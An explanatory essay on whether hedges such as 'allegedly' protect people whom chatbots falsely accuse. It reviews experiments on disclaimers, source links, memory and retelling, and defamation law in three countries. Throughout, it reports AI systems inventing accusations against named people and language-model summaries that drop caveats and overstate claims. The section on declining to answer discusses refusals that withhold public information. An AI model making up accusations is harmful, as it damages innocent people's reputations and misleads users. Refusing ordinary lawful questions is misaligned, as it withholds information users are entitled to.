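Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found a more encouraging result. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law-school admission test and guessed the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw the advice with a standing disclaimer that encouraged them to verify it. Others saw it with its uncertain words highlighted, or as hints that left the answer out. Only the disclaimer helped people follow good advice and reject bad advice,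 and only on the logic questions. The three methods generally reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, but also on right advice.

That mixed result fits the limits of a general warning, which gives readers no reason to doubt one answer more than another. Any improvement has to come from their own thinking. A reader can check advice about a logic puzzle this way, because the puzzle contains everything needed, but thinking harder can't help a reader check a claim like "Delphine Orrick stole money from the club."

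Moving the notice or putting it in bold may not help much either. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short passages about finance, health and AI, and how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The position of the disclaimer made no reliable difference. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for a bold one at the end, so the ratings are weak evidence of how much the real notices influenced people. The paper also suggests that disclaimers can increase trust by making a system seem honest, but this rests on comments from some participants, not on a measured rise in trust.

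Chatbots now rarely include specific warnings in their answers, at least in medicine. eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study that tested models from OpenAI, Google and other developers on 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images. Only 1 percent of the 2025 outputs said that the system was not qualified to give medical advice.

### From trivia to accusations

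Nearly all of these experiments used medical, exam or trivia questions, and none used an accusation against a named person. The results could be too pessimistic for accusations, because people may take more care over a neighbour's reputation than over a trivia question, and a parent who knows Orrick has her own evidence, which the participants mostly lacked.

Some differences point the other way. In the trivia game, looking up the answer was always safe, but a parent may check an accusation by asking other parents whether they have heard anything about Orrick and the club's money. She would be heeding the hedge as the provider hoped, but she would also be spreading the accusation to several more people.

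The experiments also scored people on whether their final answer was right, so reading a wrong answer did not lower the score of anyone who rejected it. None measured how people felt about anyone described in the answer. In the Berlin experiments, people disliked the accused even when they trusted the accusation less, so a hedge that helps people answer medical questions correctly could still leave Orrick worse off.

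They also do not show how readers treat a claim that they cannot check against a known answer. A participant can find out whether a treatment works, but the parent may find no page about Orrick and would have to decide whether this means that Orrick is innocent or has not been caught yet.

### Declining, leaving out the name or showing a source

The group that saw no AI answers in the medical experiment makes it possible to compare hedging with saying nothing, at least roughly. Let *p* be the chance that the AI's answer is right. A first-person hedge leaves users with more correct answers than silence does if:

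89.2*p* + 52.0(1 − *p*) > 77.9*p* + 64.7(1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is above about 53 percent. For answers stated without hedging, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 75 percent. Hedging therefore lets a system usefully give answers that are right 60 or 70 percent of the time, which it would do better to withhold if it could only state them flatly.

A chatbot's accusations may be right much less often than the 53 percent needed for a hedged answer to help users. If only 8 percent were right, as with the invented chatbot, the same figures suggest that about 55 users in 100 would reach the right answer after a hedged report, compared with about 66 after no report. This is only an illustration, because the percentages come from separate analyses of medical questions, and nearly everyone without AI answers searched the internet, where they could find good medical information.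 It also counts only the users' mistakes. If the harm to the accused counted too, a hedged accusation would have to be right more than 53 percent of the time to be worth giving.

A provider has at least four options when the parent asks whether Orrick has stolen from the club:

| What the chatbot does | If nobody has accused Orrick | If the auditor has accused her |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the accusation with a hedge | The parent reads a false accusation | The parent reads a real one but can't tell it from a false one |
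| Declines to answer | The parent reads no accusation | The parent misses the accusation |
| Answers without naming anyone | The parent gets general advice about club accounts | The parent gets the same advice and misses the accusation |
| Reports only accusations with a checked source | The parent reads no accusation | The parent learns who accused her and whether she denies it |

Declining to answer protects Orrick best if nobody has accused her, but a chatbot that refused every question about a named person's crimes would also withhold convictions that anyone can look up at a courthouse. A parent choosing between two candidates for treasurer could not learn from it that one had served a sentence for fraud. Refusals also annoy people. Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of users who disputed an answer to users who carried on was about twice as high when the answer contained a refusal, and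 nearly three times as high in conversations that began with a request for information. The first refusal protects nobody if the chatbot gives in when the parent asks again.

The wording of a refusal can also do damage. "I can't discuss the allegations against Delphine Orrick" implies that there are some. Even a neutral refusal suggests something bad if the chatbot refuses only when it has something bad to report, because users will learn the pattern. "I found no reliable report that anyone has accused her" answers the question without implying an accusation, but it is true only if the chatbot has searched.

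Leaving out names works best when the user didn't ask about anyone in particular. A chatbot could have given Volokh a useful answer about harassment at American law schools by describing how common it was and how the schools dealt with it, without naming a professor. But he had asked for examples, so an answer without any would have been less useful to him. When the parent asks about Orrick by name, a general answer doesn't address the question. A description such as "the treasurer" of a small club can also identify someone as surely as a name.

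Of the alternatives to hedging, showing sources has the best experimental support. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was right half the time. When it gave only a short, wrong answer, they agreed with it 78 percent of the time. Adding links to sources cut this to 68 percent, although most people never opened a link. The links also raised agreement with short correct answers from 67 to 73 percent. Hedges usually reduce agreement with wrong answers but also, to some extent, with right ones, a tradeoff the links avoided in this study.

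Adding an explanation worked against this. People agreed with 83 percent of wrong answers that came with an explanation and no links, and 77 percent of those that came with both. When the explanation contradicted itself, people agreed with 70 percent of wrong answers, compared with 83 percent when it was consistent. But the researchers had not planned where the contradictions would occur, and only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations contained one. A model can easily produce a false accusation that doesn't contradict itself.

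The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted the AI when it was wrong. Google's links about Wolf River Electric were real too, but none of the linked pages reported the lawsuit described in the summary. Some participants said that links alone made an answer more credible, which is dangerous if nobody has checked that the linked page supports the claim.

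Chatbots often mention sources without showing any, which leaves a user who reads "according to reports" with no report to open. Biswas and Lin detected appeals to research, reports, experts or other authorities in 31.9 percent of the answers they studied, and written-out web addresses in 1.33 percent. Correcting for false alarms in their detection method would lower the first figure to about 21 percent, and some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved.

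Requiring a checked source also has drawbacks. The provider has to search for a source for every accusation and compare the two, which takes time and computing power. The search will miss accusations found only on paper, in a local archive or behind a paywall, and a page that passes the check may be wrong. But this rule would let the parent read about a conviction reported in the local newspaper, and it would stop an accusation the model had made up.

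## What is left of the hedge after memory, retelling and summary

Most experiments on hedging tested people within minutes. The parent may not vote on the treasurer until the club's annual meeting, months after asking the chatbot about her. By then the parent may have forgotten the hedge, heard the false accusation again from a neighbour, or read a summary that left the hedge out.

### The sleeper effect

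During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and other psychologists showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and measured their opinions either five days or nine weeks later. The film had changed opinions more after nine weeks than after five days, which the researchers called the sleeper effect. Hovland first thought that people forgot the distrusted source of a message sooner than its content. But in later experiments people could still name the untrustworthy source when asked, so he concluded that they had stopped connecting it with the message.

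Psychologists call a reason to doubt a message a discounting cue. It can be an unreliable source, a note that the message is false, or a reservation in the text. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the idea to "disputed" tags on false news. A reader who has seen the tag may later get the same article from a friend, without the tag, and believe it.

The sleeper effect has been hard to reproduce, as Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988) acknowledge in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 data sets in which the first delayed test came an average of 18 days after the message. Agreement with messages that came with a reason to doubt them rose by 0.08 standard deviations, but it rose just as much among people who had seen no message. Agreement with messages from trusted sources fell by 0.21 standard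 deviations. On average, then, the doubted messages did not gain force, but the gap between them and the trusted messages narrowed as the trusted ones faded.

Under some conditions, the doubted messages did become more persuasive over time, by about 0.25 standard deviations. The cue to doubt the message had to come after it, and people had to be able and motivated to think about the message, for instance because the subject affected them or they already knew something about it. A parent with children in the club would probably meet the second condition, and both "(low confidence)" and the small print under a chat window come after the accusation. Putting the doubt first might prevent the later rise, but it might also weaken the accusation less initially. Immediately after reading, engaged readers who got the cue last were less persuaded than people who got it first or were less engaged.

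This is only indirect evidence about "allegedly". The messages averaged 510 words and typically contained five arguments, which makes them more like ChatGPT's detailed false answer about Jonathan Turley than a single sentence about a treasurer. Only two of the 72 data sets used reservations within the text, and neither showed a reliable change over time.

*When the Unlikely Becomes Likely* (Stanley, Yang and Marsh, 2019) tested short qualifiers directly. People studied statements marked with words such as "improbable" or "impossible", and two days later rated how true those statements and some new ones were. They rated the familiar statements as more likely to be true than the new ones, even when every qualifier had cast doubt. Further studies suggested that this did not depend on whether people remembered the qualifiers. The researchers' explanation is that familiar statements are easier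 to read, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

A provider choosing between a hedged accusation and none faces the same comparison. After reading "it is improbable that Delphine Orrick stole money", the parent might later find the theft more believable than if the chatbot had never mentioned it. Two days is much shorter than the wait for an annual meeting, but longer delays are rare in this research. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, which covers studies of how repetition makes claims seem true, classified 361 results by delay, and about three quarters came from tests within a day.

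### A denial and an explanation

People can also remember a correction and still reason from the claim it corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In the standard experiment, people read that a warehouse has burned down and that it contained flammable chemicals, then learn that there were no chemicals. Some accept the correction but still blame the chemicals for the fire. They do this less if they learn that arson caused it.

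In *Displacing misinformation about events*, Nyhan and Reifler adapted this experiment to a false suspicion about a person. They showed 1,000 American adults a series of short news items about a fictional state senator who had suddenly resigned. One group read only about the resignation. A second also read hedged reports linking it to a bribery investigation, including "rumors" and "unconfirmed reports" that a donor "may have implicated" him. A third read the same reports, followed by the senator's denial and a letter from prosecutors confirming that he was not under investigation. The fourth read all of this and also that he had resigned because a university had hired him as its president, which he had been unable to announce earlier.

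Everyone then did some word puzzles, to clear the news items from their immediate memory, before giving their opinions:

| What people read | Opinion of the senator (1–6, higher is better) | Likelihood of bribery or other crimes (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation only | 2.75 | 2.86 |
| Hedged reports of an investigation | 2.17 | 3.65 |
| The reports, then a denial and the letter | 2.36 | 3.41 |
| The reports, then a denial, the letter and the new job | 2.83 | 2.93 |

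The denial and the letter undid less than a third of the increase in suspicion of the senator, while adding his new job as an explanation undid about nine tenths of it. People who had read the explanation still thought, on average, that it was "somewhat likely" he had resigned because of a bribery investigation. When the researchers weighted the answers to match the population, the explanation's advantage over the denial was less certain for some questions. The new job was also a university presidency, an honour that might have improved people's opinion of him by itself.

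The experiment shows that heavily hedged reports can leave a suspicion that even good evidence doesn't remove. It had no version that stated the bribery as fact, so it can't show whether the hedges reduced the damage.

Orrick would find it harder to offer an explanation. The senator's new job explained his resignation, but no money is missing from the swimming club, so there is no event to explain. "Nobody has ever accused Orrick" is only a denial. The best substitute may be to explain the accusation itself, for example by saying that the chatbot had confused her with a D. Orrick convicted in another town. Canadian newspapers did something like this for Ashley MacIsaac when they traced Google's false statement to another man with the same surname. Nyhan and Reifler did not test whether this works as well as explaining an event.

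### From one person to the next

Kreiss, Franke and Degen (2019), in *Uncertain evidence statements and guilt perception in iterative reproductions of crime stories*, studied what happens to hedges when a story is retold repeatedly. Seventy-four students read short crime reports containing words such as "allegedly" and "nearly", then typed each story from memory. Other students read those versions and did the same, for a total of five retellings. The average story shrank from 159 words to 25, and hedges made up a smaller share of the remaining text.

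The researchers then had 4,573 other people each read one version of one story and rate how likely the suspects were to be guilty. Later versions did not make the suspects seem guiltier, as they should have if hedges were all that held back suspicion. Ratings of guilt tended to fall over the retellings for the half of the original stories that ended with police calling the evidence overwhelming, and stayed about level for the half that ended with police warning against rushed conclusions.

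Readers still gave lower ratings to suspects in stories that had started with weak evidence, so some of the police's warning survived. The warning was a whole sentence about the state of the evidence, so a student could forget its wording and still pass on the point. However, the experiment did not compare such a sentence with a single "allegedly", and its count of hedges included words like "about", which tend to disappear along with the numbers they qualify.

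Retelling did more damage to expressions of doubt in *Lost in Transmission* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2024), a set of experiments with more than 5,000 people. Participants heard a forecast about house prices or a retailer's revenue and were paid to retell it accurately in a recording for someone else. Some forecasts predicted a rise and others a fall, and the speaker sounded either reliable or unreliable, for example by saying "definitely" or "possibly".

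A single retelling removed 34 percent of the prediction's effect on what listeners believed the speaker had forecast, and 91 percent of the effect that signs of reliability had on how reliable they thought the forecast was. Only a third of the retellings mentioned reliability. People who heard the original recordings gave unreliable forecasts about half as much weight as reliable ones, but people who heard the retellings gave both the same weight.

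The people retelling the forecasts could say how reliable they were when asked afterwards. They also thought reliability was as important as the prediction, but it didn't come to mind while they were speaking. When they had to tick a box for both kinds of information before recording, and a reminder stayed on the screen, they passed on the reliability as well as they did the prediction. A provider could show a similar reminder when a user copies or shares an answer, but not when the parent talks to a neighbour beside the pool.

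Both studies suggest that strong and weak claims become more alike as people repeat them. This is a problem for someone a chatbot has falsely accused, because her neighbours may give the invented accusation the same weight as a real one. But in the forecast experiments, retelling reduced the average effect on listeners' beliefs, because part of the prediction was lost too.

People also leave out sources when they retell a rumour. Altay, Claidière and Mercier (2020), in *It happened to a friend of a friend*, asked people to pass on invented rumours, such as one about a bear escaping from a zoo. When a friend told them the rumour and said "a friend told me", they usually attributed it to "a friend", leaving out one of the two people. In another experiment, people rated how sure they were that a rumour was true, from 1 to 7. Ratings averaged 4.11 when the rumour came from a friend of a friend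 with a credible connection, such as a father who worked at the zoo, and 3.33 when there was one more friend in between. A repeat found a smaller difference, 3.68 against 3.19.

A chatbot may write "the auditor has accused Orrick" when the auditor has accused nobody. A parent who reads this may tell a neighbour "the auditor has accused her" and never mention the chatbot. The neighbour would then have no reason to ask whether a machine had made up the accusation.

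Hedges may do more good by stopping people from repeating a claim. In *Hedges enhance memory but inhibit retelling* (2012), listeners who retold a conversation were less likely to include hedged details than unhedged ones. The chains of crime stories could not show this benefit because the students had to retell what they read. But when listeners in the 2012 study answered questions by themselves, they remembered hedged details better than details marked with "like", as in "it was, like, twenty". The details were quantities, not accusations. If accusations work the same way, "allegedly" might keep the parent from repeating the accusation to the neighbour, but the parent might still remember it when voting.

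### The estimate of Iraq's weapons

Professional writers lose qualifiers too. *Against conventional wisdom* describes how technical language and uncertainty systematically disappear as research moves from a scientific paper to a press release and then to the news.

In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies finished a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, and a few days later the government published an unclassified version. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the two in its 2004 report on prewar intelligence about Iraq. The classified text read "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs", while the public version left out "We judge that". In the classified text, the agencies also admitted that they had "little specific information" about Iraq's stock of chemical weapons, then estimated its size. The public version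 gave an estimate but left out this caveat.

The public version kept the word "probably" in its estimate of the stockpile, so readers could tell that the estimate was uncertain but not how little evidence there was. It also mentioned that some specialists doubted whether Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for a nuclear programme, but omitted that these doubters included the Department of Energy, whose staff knew most about the equipment. The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

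But the estimate would have been wrong even with every caveat kept. Iraq turned out to have no such stockpile, and the committee found that most of the main judgements in the classified version also went beyond the evidence. Likewise, summarising a false accusation faithfully does not make it true.

### Summaries by language models

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes that make a finding broader: dropping the limits on whom it applies to, moving it from the past tense to the present, and turning it into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's 100 summaries of them.

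Asking for accuracy made most of the models more likely to draw broad conclusions. When the prompt told ChatGPT-4o not to introduce any inaccuracies, the number of broad conclusions rose from 65 to 80. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it fell from 31 to 24, and the Claude models overall did not differ reliably from the original texts. Reducing the randomness of a model's wording to the minimum cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent. Doctors who summarised medical articles for a professional digest did not reliably broaden the findings, while the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries of the same articles.

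These models date from early 2025 or before, so the results may not apply to current ones. But most of the newer models in the study overgeneralised more than the older ones, which is a reason not to assume that the problem has gone away by itself.

The overstated summaries often still contained hedges such as "may" and "suggests", so a provider that checked only whether its summaries kept the hedges would miss this kind of error. For example, a model could summarise "Orrick may have entered one payment in the wrong column in March" as "Orrick may mismanage club funds". The summary keeps the "may" but changes the claim from a single bookkeeping mistake to general mismanagement.

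A summary of news about people, unlike a summary of a scientific abstract, also has to keep track of who accused whom. Peters and Chin-Yee cite misrepresentation rates for news summaries that ranged from 15 percent for GPT models to 34 percent for Gemini. Those rates cover misrepresentation in general, so they don't show how often a summary stated an accusation as fact. The two American lawsuits over AI summaries concern that error. They allege that the summaries overstated the accusations in published documents, but no court has decided whether this happened.

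### One accusation in two summaries

Suppose someone has now accused Orrick, and the accusation is still false. The local newspaper reports: "A former member claimed on Tuesday that the treasurer, Delphine Orrick, had kept £340 in pool fees. Orrick denied it and offered to show the receipts. The club's auditor will look at the accounts in May, as she does every year."

A search engine summarises the article: "Delphine Orrick, treasurer of a swimming club, faces allegations that she kept £340 in pool fees. An audit is planned for May." Someone later asks a chatbot who Orrick is, and it answers from that summary: "Delphine Orrick is a swimming club treasurer facing an audit over missing pool fees."

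| | Newspaper | First summary | Second summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuser | One former member | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Orrick's reply | Denial and an offer of receipts | Missing | Missing |
| Audit | Happens every year | Planned for May | A response to the missing fees |
| The money | Kept, according to the former member | Kept, according to "allegations" | Missing, as a fact |

The hedge disappears in the second summary, but the first has already lost most of what would have helped the parent judge the accusation. "Faces allegations" is accurate, and a lawyer might prefer it to naming the accuser, but it no longer shows that the claim came from one person. Without the words "as she does every year", the audit also looks like a consequence of the allegations. The second summary states that connection and adds that the fees are missing, which nobody has established.

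Comparing the second summary with the first would show that the word "allegations" had been dropped, but not that Orrick had denied the claim or that the audit happens every year, because only the newspaper article contains those facts. A provider should therefore check each summary against the original report. It could also require any summary of an accusation to include who made the accusation and the accused person's reply. "A former member says Orrick kept £340 in pool fees, and she denies it" includes both and is shorter than the first summary.

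### Who opens the sources

The search engine's summary would normally link to the newspaper, where a reader could find the denial, but few readers click such links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. Users clicked a source in the summary in 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent when there was no summary. They ended their browsing session in 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 percent without.

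The study counted all kinds of searches, and someone who only wants to know when a shop closes has no reason to open a source. An employer checking an applicant may be more careful. The researchers also matched clicks to at most three links in each summary, so they may have missed a few. But even if the true share were several times higher, most people would still see only the summary.

Longer searches are also more likely to produce an AI summary. Only 8 percent of searches with one or two words produced one, compared with 53 percent of those with ten or more. A parent who typed "Delphine Orrick" would therefore probably get a list of links. A parent who already suspected her might type "Has Delphine Orrick ever stolen money from the swimming club", which is ten words long, and would be more likely to get a summary and less likely to open the article in which she denied it.

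## How defamation law treats a repeated or qualified accusation

A person who loses a job or a customer because of a false accusation can sue for defamation. American judges often take the elements of the claim from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of case law (excerpted in Yale Law Tech, 2021). The claim requires that the defendant communicated a false and defamatory statement about the claimant to someone else, at least negligently and without a legal privilege. For some kinds of statement, she must also show a specific loss. A statement is defamatory if it tends to lower her in the community's estimation or to deter others from dealing with her. The second possibility matters to Orrick because a parent who thinks the theft unlikely may still vote for someone else.

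In the United States, a claimant who sues a media company over a matter of public concern has to prove that the statement was false. Politicians and other public figures must also prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. English law is harder on defendants. The claimant need not show negligence, and the defendant has to prove that the statement was true. Since 2013, however, an English claimant has had to show serious harm to her reputation.

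### Repeating what somebody else said

Suppose a parent wrongly tells the village newspaper that Orrick stole from the club, and the newspaper prints "A parent says Orrick stole from the club". Under the repetition rule, set out in section 578 of the Restatement, someone who repeats a defamatory statement "is subject to liability as if he had originally published it". The newspaper would therefore have to defend the accusation itself, even though it quoted the parent accurately. American law makes exceptions for people who merely deliver other people's words, such as newsagents, and a federal statute gives almost complete immunity to those who repost other people's material online.

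English judges have followed the repetition rule for nearly two centuries, according to the High Court's *Brown v Bower & Anor* (2017). In 1964 Lord Devlin said that a speaker cannot escape liability by "putting the libel behind a prefix" like "it is rumoured that" and then proving that the rumour existed. Otherwise anyone could safely spread a lie by attributing it to rumour, and a newspaper could make the rumour easier to prove by spreading it to more people.

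Lord Justice Simon Brown gave a psychological reason in the Court of Appeal case *Mark v Associated Newspapers Limited* (2002). He argued that if A tells B that C calls D a scoundrel, B will think as badly of D as if C had told him directly. He offered no evidence, but the Berlin experiments with "allegedly" later found much the same thing.

Openly doubting a rumour may not protect the person who repeats it. The Volokh Conspiracy describes a 1985 case in which a Rhode Island newspaper reported a rumour accusing a property developer of arson and added that some residents were stretching the facts. The state's highest court held that the report could still be defamatory.

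### "In my opinion"

A speaker could try to avoid the repetition rule by presenting the accusation as his own view, with a phrase like "I think" or "in my opinion".

The US Supreme Court case *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990) concerned a newspaper column that implied, without proof, that a school wrestling coach had lied under oath. The column ran on the sports page under the heading "TD Says", after the writer's initials. In a related case, Ohio's highest court had concluded that even the most gullible reader would recognise the column as opinion.

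The Supreme Court disagreed and refused to create a separate constitutional protection for opinions. Someone who says "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that he knows facts showing that Jones lied, and the sentence can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar". Stating those facts does not necessarily protect the speaker, because they may be wrong or incomplete. The ruling allowed the coach's case to continue but did not decide whether he should win.

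Defamation law still protects many opinions. A media company can be liable for a statement on a matter of public concern only if the statement is provably false, so a columnist may call a mayor ignorant for admiring Marx. The law also protects obvious exaggeration. Neither protection covers "I think Orrick stole money from the club", because a court can establish whether she stole it and readers would take the sentence literally.

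In a footnote, the Court pointed out that "I think Jones lied" can be false in two ways: the speaker may not think so, or Jones may not have lied. A defamation claim ordinarily rests on the second. To show that "I think she stole money" is false in this second way, Orrick would not have to settle whether a chatbot thinks anything.

*Milkovich* changed less than journalists had feared. Parker (2009), in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co*, quotes two lawyers who found that defendants began to argue "rhetorical hyperbole" where they had once argued "opinion", and that most courts reached the results they would have reached anyway. The hyperbole argument helps a columnist who rants, but is less useful to a provider whose chatbot makes accusations in polite language.

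The English Court of Appeal accepted in 2025 that an opinion may damage a reputation less than a statement of fact does, depending on its context, according to Simkins' *Ruling on serious harm overturned in Laurence Fox Twitter spat*.

### Guilt, suspicion and grounds to investigate

Weaker wording can matter a great deal in England, because it can change what the defendant has to prove. In June 2000 *The Sun* published a suspicion, which police later found groundless, that a children's nurse had hastened the deaths of patients. She sued, and in the Court of Appeal's *Chase v Newsgroup Newspapers Ltd* (2002) Lord Justice Brooke distinguished three meanings that such a report might have. Applied to Orrick, they look like this:

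| Meaning | Example | What the defendant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | "Orrick stole money from the club" | That she stole it |
| Reasonable grounds to suspect | "There is good reason to suspect Orrick of stealing" | Facts that justified the suspicion at the time, normally including something she did |
| Grounds to investigate | "Somebody should look into whether Orrick stole" | Facts that justified an investigation |

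*The Sun* tried to defend the middle meaning. It pointed out that the nurse's employer had suspended her after a complaint, that colleagues had made allegations about her, and that police had carried out 155 interviews. The court threw out this part of the defence because the newspaper had to show that the nurse's own conduct gave reasonable grounds for suspicion, and it was relying largely on other people's accusations. It also could not rely on anything that happened after publication. The newspaper proposed the lowest meaning too, but the judges thought its articles had plainly gone further.

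The court did not exclude second-hand evidence altogether. Under a 1995 statute, a defendant may use hearsay to prove what the claimant did, but judges must consider how many people it passed through and whether any of them had a motive to mislead. By contrast, Law Gazette's *The three degrees, suspicious minds and hearsay* explains that the mere fact of an official inquiry cannot prove reasonable grounds for suspicion, though it may be enough to prove the lowest meaning.

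The repetition rule puts a newspaper that repeats an accusation in the same position as the accuser, but it does not automatically make "the auditor alleges that Orrick stole" mean that she stole. In *Brown v Bower*, a dispute over a book's mention of an unproven accusation against a government minister, Mr Justice Nicklin held that a report conveys guilt only if the writer adopts or endorses the accusation. Otherwise, he noted, it would make no difference whether someone had "proved", "alleged", "suggested" or "hinted" that a person was a thief. Simply repeating the accusation can be enough to endorse it, but other parts of the text may show that the writer is not vouching for it. The writer is still responsible for spreading whatever meaning the report does convey.

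The Court of Appeal confirmed this approach in *Hemming v Poulton* (2025). In a video interview, a journalist had discussed an unproven allegation that a former MP had committed a serious crime. The former MP argued that the repetition rule made the video an assertion of guilt. The judges replied that the rule's main function is "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It helps a court work out how an ordinary reader would respond but does not dictate the answer.

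The journalist's hedges were unusually explicit. She had said that she was making no accusations against him and did not know whether the story was true, according to Casemine's *Hemming v Poulton [2025] EWCA Civ 1494*. The court agreed that the video meant only that there were grounds to investigate, but it still classed that meaning as a defamatory statement of fact. The hedges therefore reduced what she might have to prove but did not end the case.

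In the earlier case of *Bennett v News Group Newspapers*, the Court of Appeal took a similar view of investigations. It thought that saying a police officer was under investigation was defamatory, but less so than saying his own conduct had made people suspicious. In *Jameel, Abdul Latif Jameel Company Limited v The Wall Street Journal Europe*, the judges found the line between grounds for suspicion and grounds for investigation "somewhat blurred" in an article that falsely connected a businessman with terrorism.

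An English court chooses from these meanings the one that a reasonable reader would take from the words. Neither side may call actual readers to say how they understood them. Judges admit that this is artificial, and the experiments on probability words show how much so. A judge who ruled that "possibly" conveyed only grounds to investigate might be right about the average reader and still overlook the employer who took it to mean that a crime was probable.

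### A correction further down the page

The same rule can defeat a defamation claim when the accusation is published with a correction. In the early 1990s, the *News of the World* printed a pornographic photograph with the faces of two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* superimposed on it. Someone who saw only the headline and pictures might have wrongly thought that the actors had taken part, but the article explained that a computer game had used their faces without their knowledge.

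The actors accepted that the article as a whole did not defame them, but argued that it did so to readers who had looked only at the headline and pictures. Tan (1995) reports in *Libel cannot be based on just the headlines* that the House of Lords, then the highest British court, dismissed their appeal. Judges must consider the damaging words and the correction (traditionally the "bane and antidote") together. Lord Bridge thought people who read no further could hardly be called reasonable, fair-minded readers.

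In *Charleston and Another v News Group Newspapers Ltd and Another*, Lord Nicholls agreed with the result but warned newspapers not to rely on it too heavily, because an ordinary reader might not notice "curative words tucked away further down the article", especially on a continuation page.

Hardly any people who read AI summaries open the linked articles, so very few would count as reasonable readers of those articles by Lord Bridge's standard. The parties in *Charleston* had also agreed that the headline, photographs and text were a single publication. A search engine's summary and a newspaper's article have different publishers, so a provider could not safely assume that a court would read them together.

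### Reporting a suspicion in Germany

German courts look beyond the wording to what the publisher did beforehand. LG Augsburg's *Verdachtsberichterstattung* (2026), a judgment of the regional court in Augsburg that takes its title from the German term for reporting a suspicion, sets out four conditions:

- The publisher has a minimum of evidence that the suspicion is true.
- The report does not present the person as already proven guilty.
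- The publisher has normally asked the person for a response before publication.
- The matter is serious enough for the public to need to know about it.

In a German case, an animal-protection association posted a video on social media that suggested, without proof, that cruelty to rabbits was routine at a named farmer's business. The association argued that it had reported only facts and left open who was responsible. The court decided that an ordinary viewer would suspect the farmer. It also treated reporting indications of unlawful conduct the same as reporting a suspicion of it, so a writer in Germany gains little by changing "Orrick is suspected of theft" to "there are indications that Orrick stole".

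The association failed to meet two of the four conditions. It had not asked the farmer for a response, and it could not rely on another news organisation's interview with him because its own video did not include his denial. The questions it sent him after publication came too late. The video also treated the accusations as established and left out anything in his favour. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the association had enough evidence.

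One of the association's claims resembled Google's false report of a lawsuit against Wolf River Electric. The video stated that the business knew in advance about an official inspection. The association's investigator had heard this from other people and wasn't sure what kind of inspection they meant. The district authority said that no inspection had taken place while the investigator was there. Because the association had the burden of proof, the court treated the claim as untrue.

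The ruling was preliminary, but it upheld an order against identifying the farmer in such a report, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, even though the association had already deleted the video. The farmer told the judges that egg sales had collapsed and that he had cut his flock by 40 percent. The judges stressed that the association did professional journalistic work and had 111,000 followers on the account. They did not say that a private person chatting about a neighbour would have to meet the same conditions.

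### Lawsuits that exist and lawsuits that do not

News organisations could hardly cover a trial if they had to prove every accusation a witness made. The law therefore protects fair and accurate reports of official proceedings, such as court hearings and parliamentary debates. If the swimming club sued Orrick and wrongly told the court that she had stolen £340, the local newspaper could report what the club had said. The paper would lose this fair report privilege if it raised the sum to £3,400 or reported the accusation as a finding by the judge.

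Some American courts also recognise a neutral reportage privilege, which covers accusations made outside official proceedings. It dates from *Edwards v. National Audubon Society*, a 1977 federal appeal decision. Buell explains in *Start Spreading the News* that it protects neutral news reports of potentially defamatory statements by reputable figures. The privilege exists because an accusation by a prominent organisation can be news even if it turns out to be false. England has a comparable defence for accurate and impartial accounts of a dispute on a matter of public interest.

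Suppose instead that the club has not sued anybody, and the newspaper prints "According to court records, the club is suing Orrick over stolen pool fees". No such records exist, so the report cannot be an accurate account of them. Neutral reportage doesn't help either, because the club has accused nobody, and the newspaper has misrepresented the club as well as Orrick. Both privileges depend on accurate attribution, which an invented accusation lacks. Google's false summary about Wolf River also lacked it.

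If the newspaper explained that it had made an honest mistake, that could affect whether an American court found it negligent, but it would still have reported a lawsuit that did not exist.

### One sentence in three countries

Suppose a village newspaper prints "Delphine Orrick allegedly stole money from the club", but nobody has ever alleged this. A newspaper is a simpler example than a chatbot because courts have only begun to rule on AI output.

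In the United States, "allegedly" would not stop the sentence from being defamatory, because the repetition rule would apply even if someone had accused Orrick. She would still have to show that the newspaper was at least negligent, and printing an allegation without checking that anybody had made it would be good evidence of negligence. If the subject were a matter of public concern, she would also have to prove that she had not stolen. To recover more than her actual losses in that case, she would have to show that the newspaper knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. A hedge could hurt the newspaper here, because an editor who added "allegedly" because he seriously doubted the story would have trouble claiming that he had believed it.

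In England, the newspaper could argue that "allegedly" conveyed only suspicion. Orrick would reply that a bare "allegedly", with no accuser, denial or other context, endorses the accusation. The newspaper's truth defence would fail on either reading, because it could not prove that Orrick stole, that she had done anything suspicious, or that there was anything to investigate. She would still need to show serious harm, which might be difficult if only a few people had read the sentence and they all trusted her.

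In Germany, "allegedly" might help the newspaper show that it had not presented Orrick as guilty. But the newspaper would still have no evidence and no response from her, and an accusation about a small club's money might not be serious enough to justify naming her. A court could order the newspaper not to repeat the accusation.

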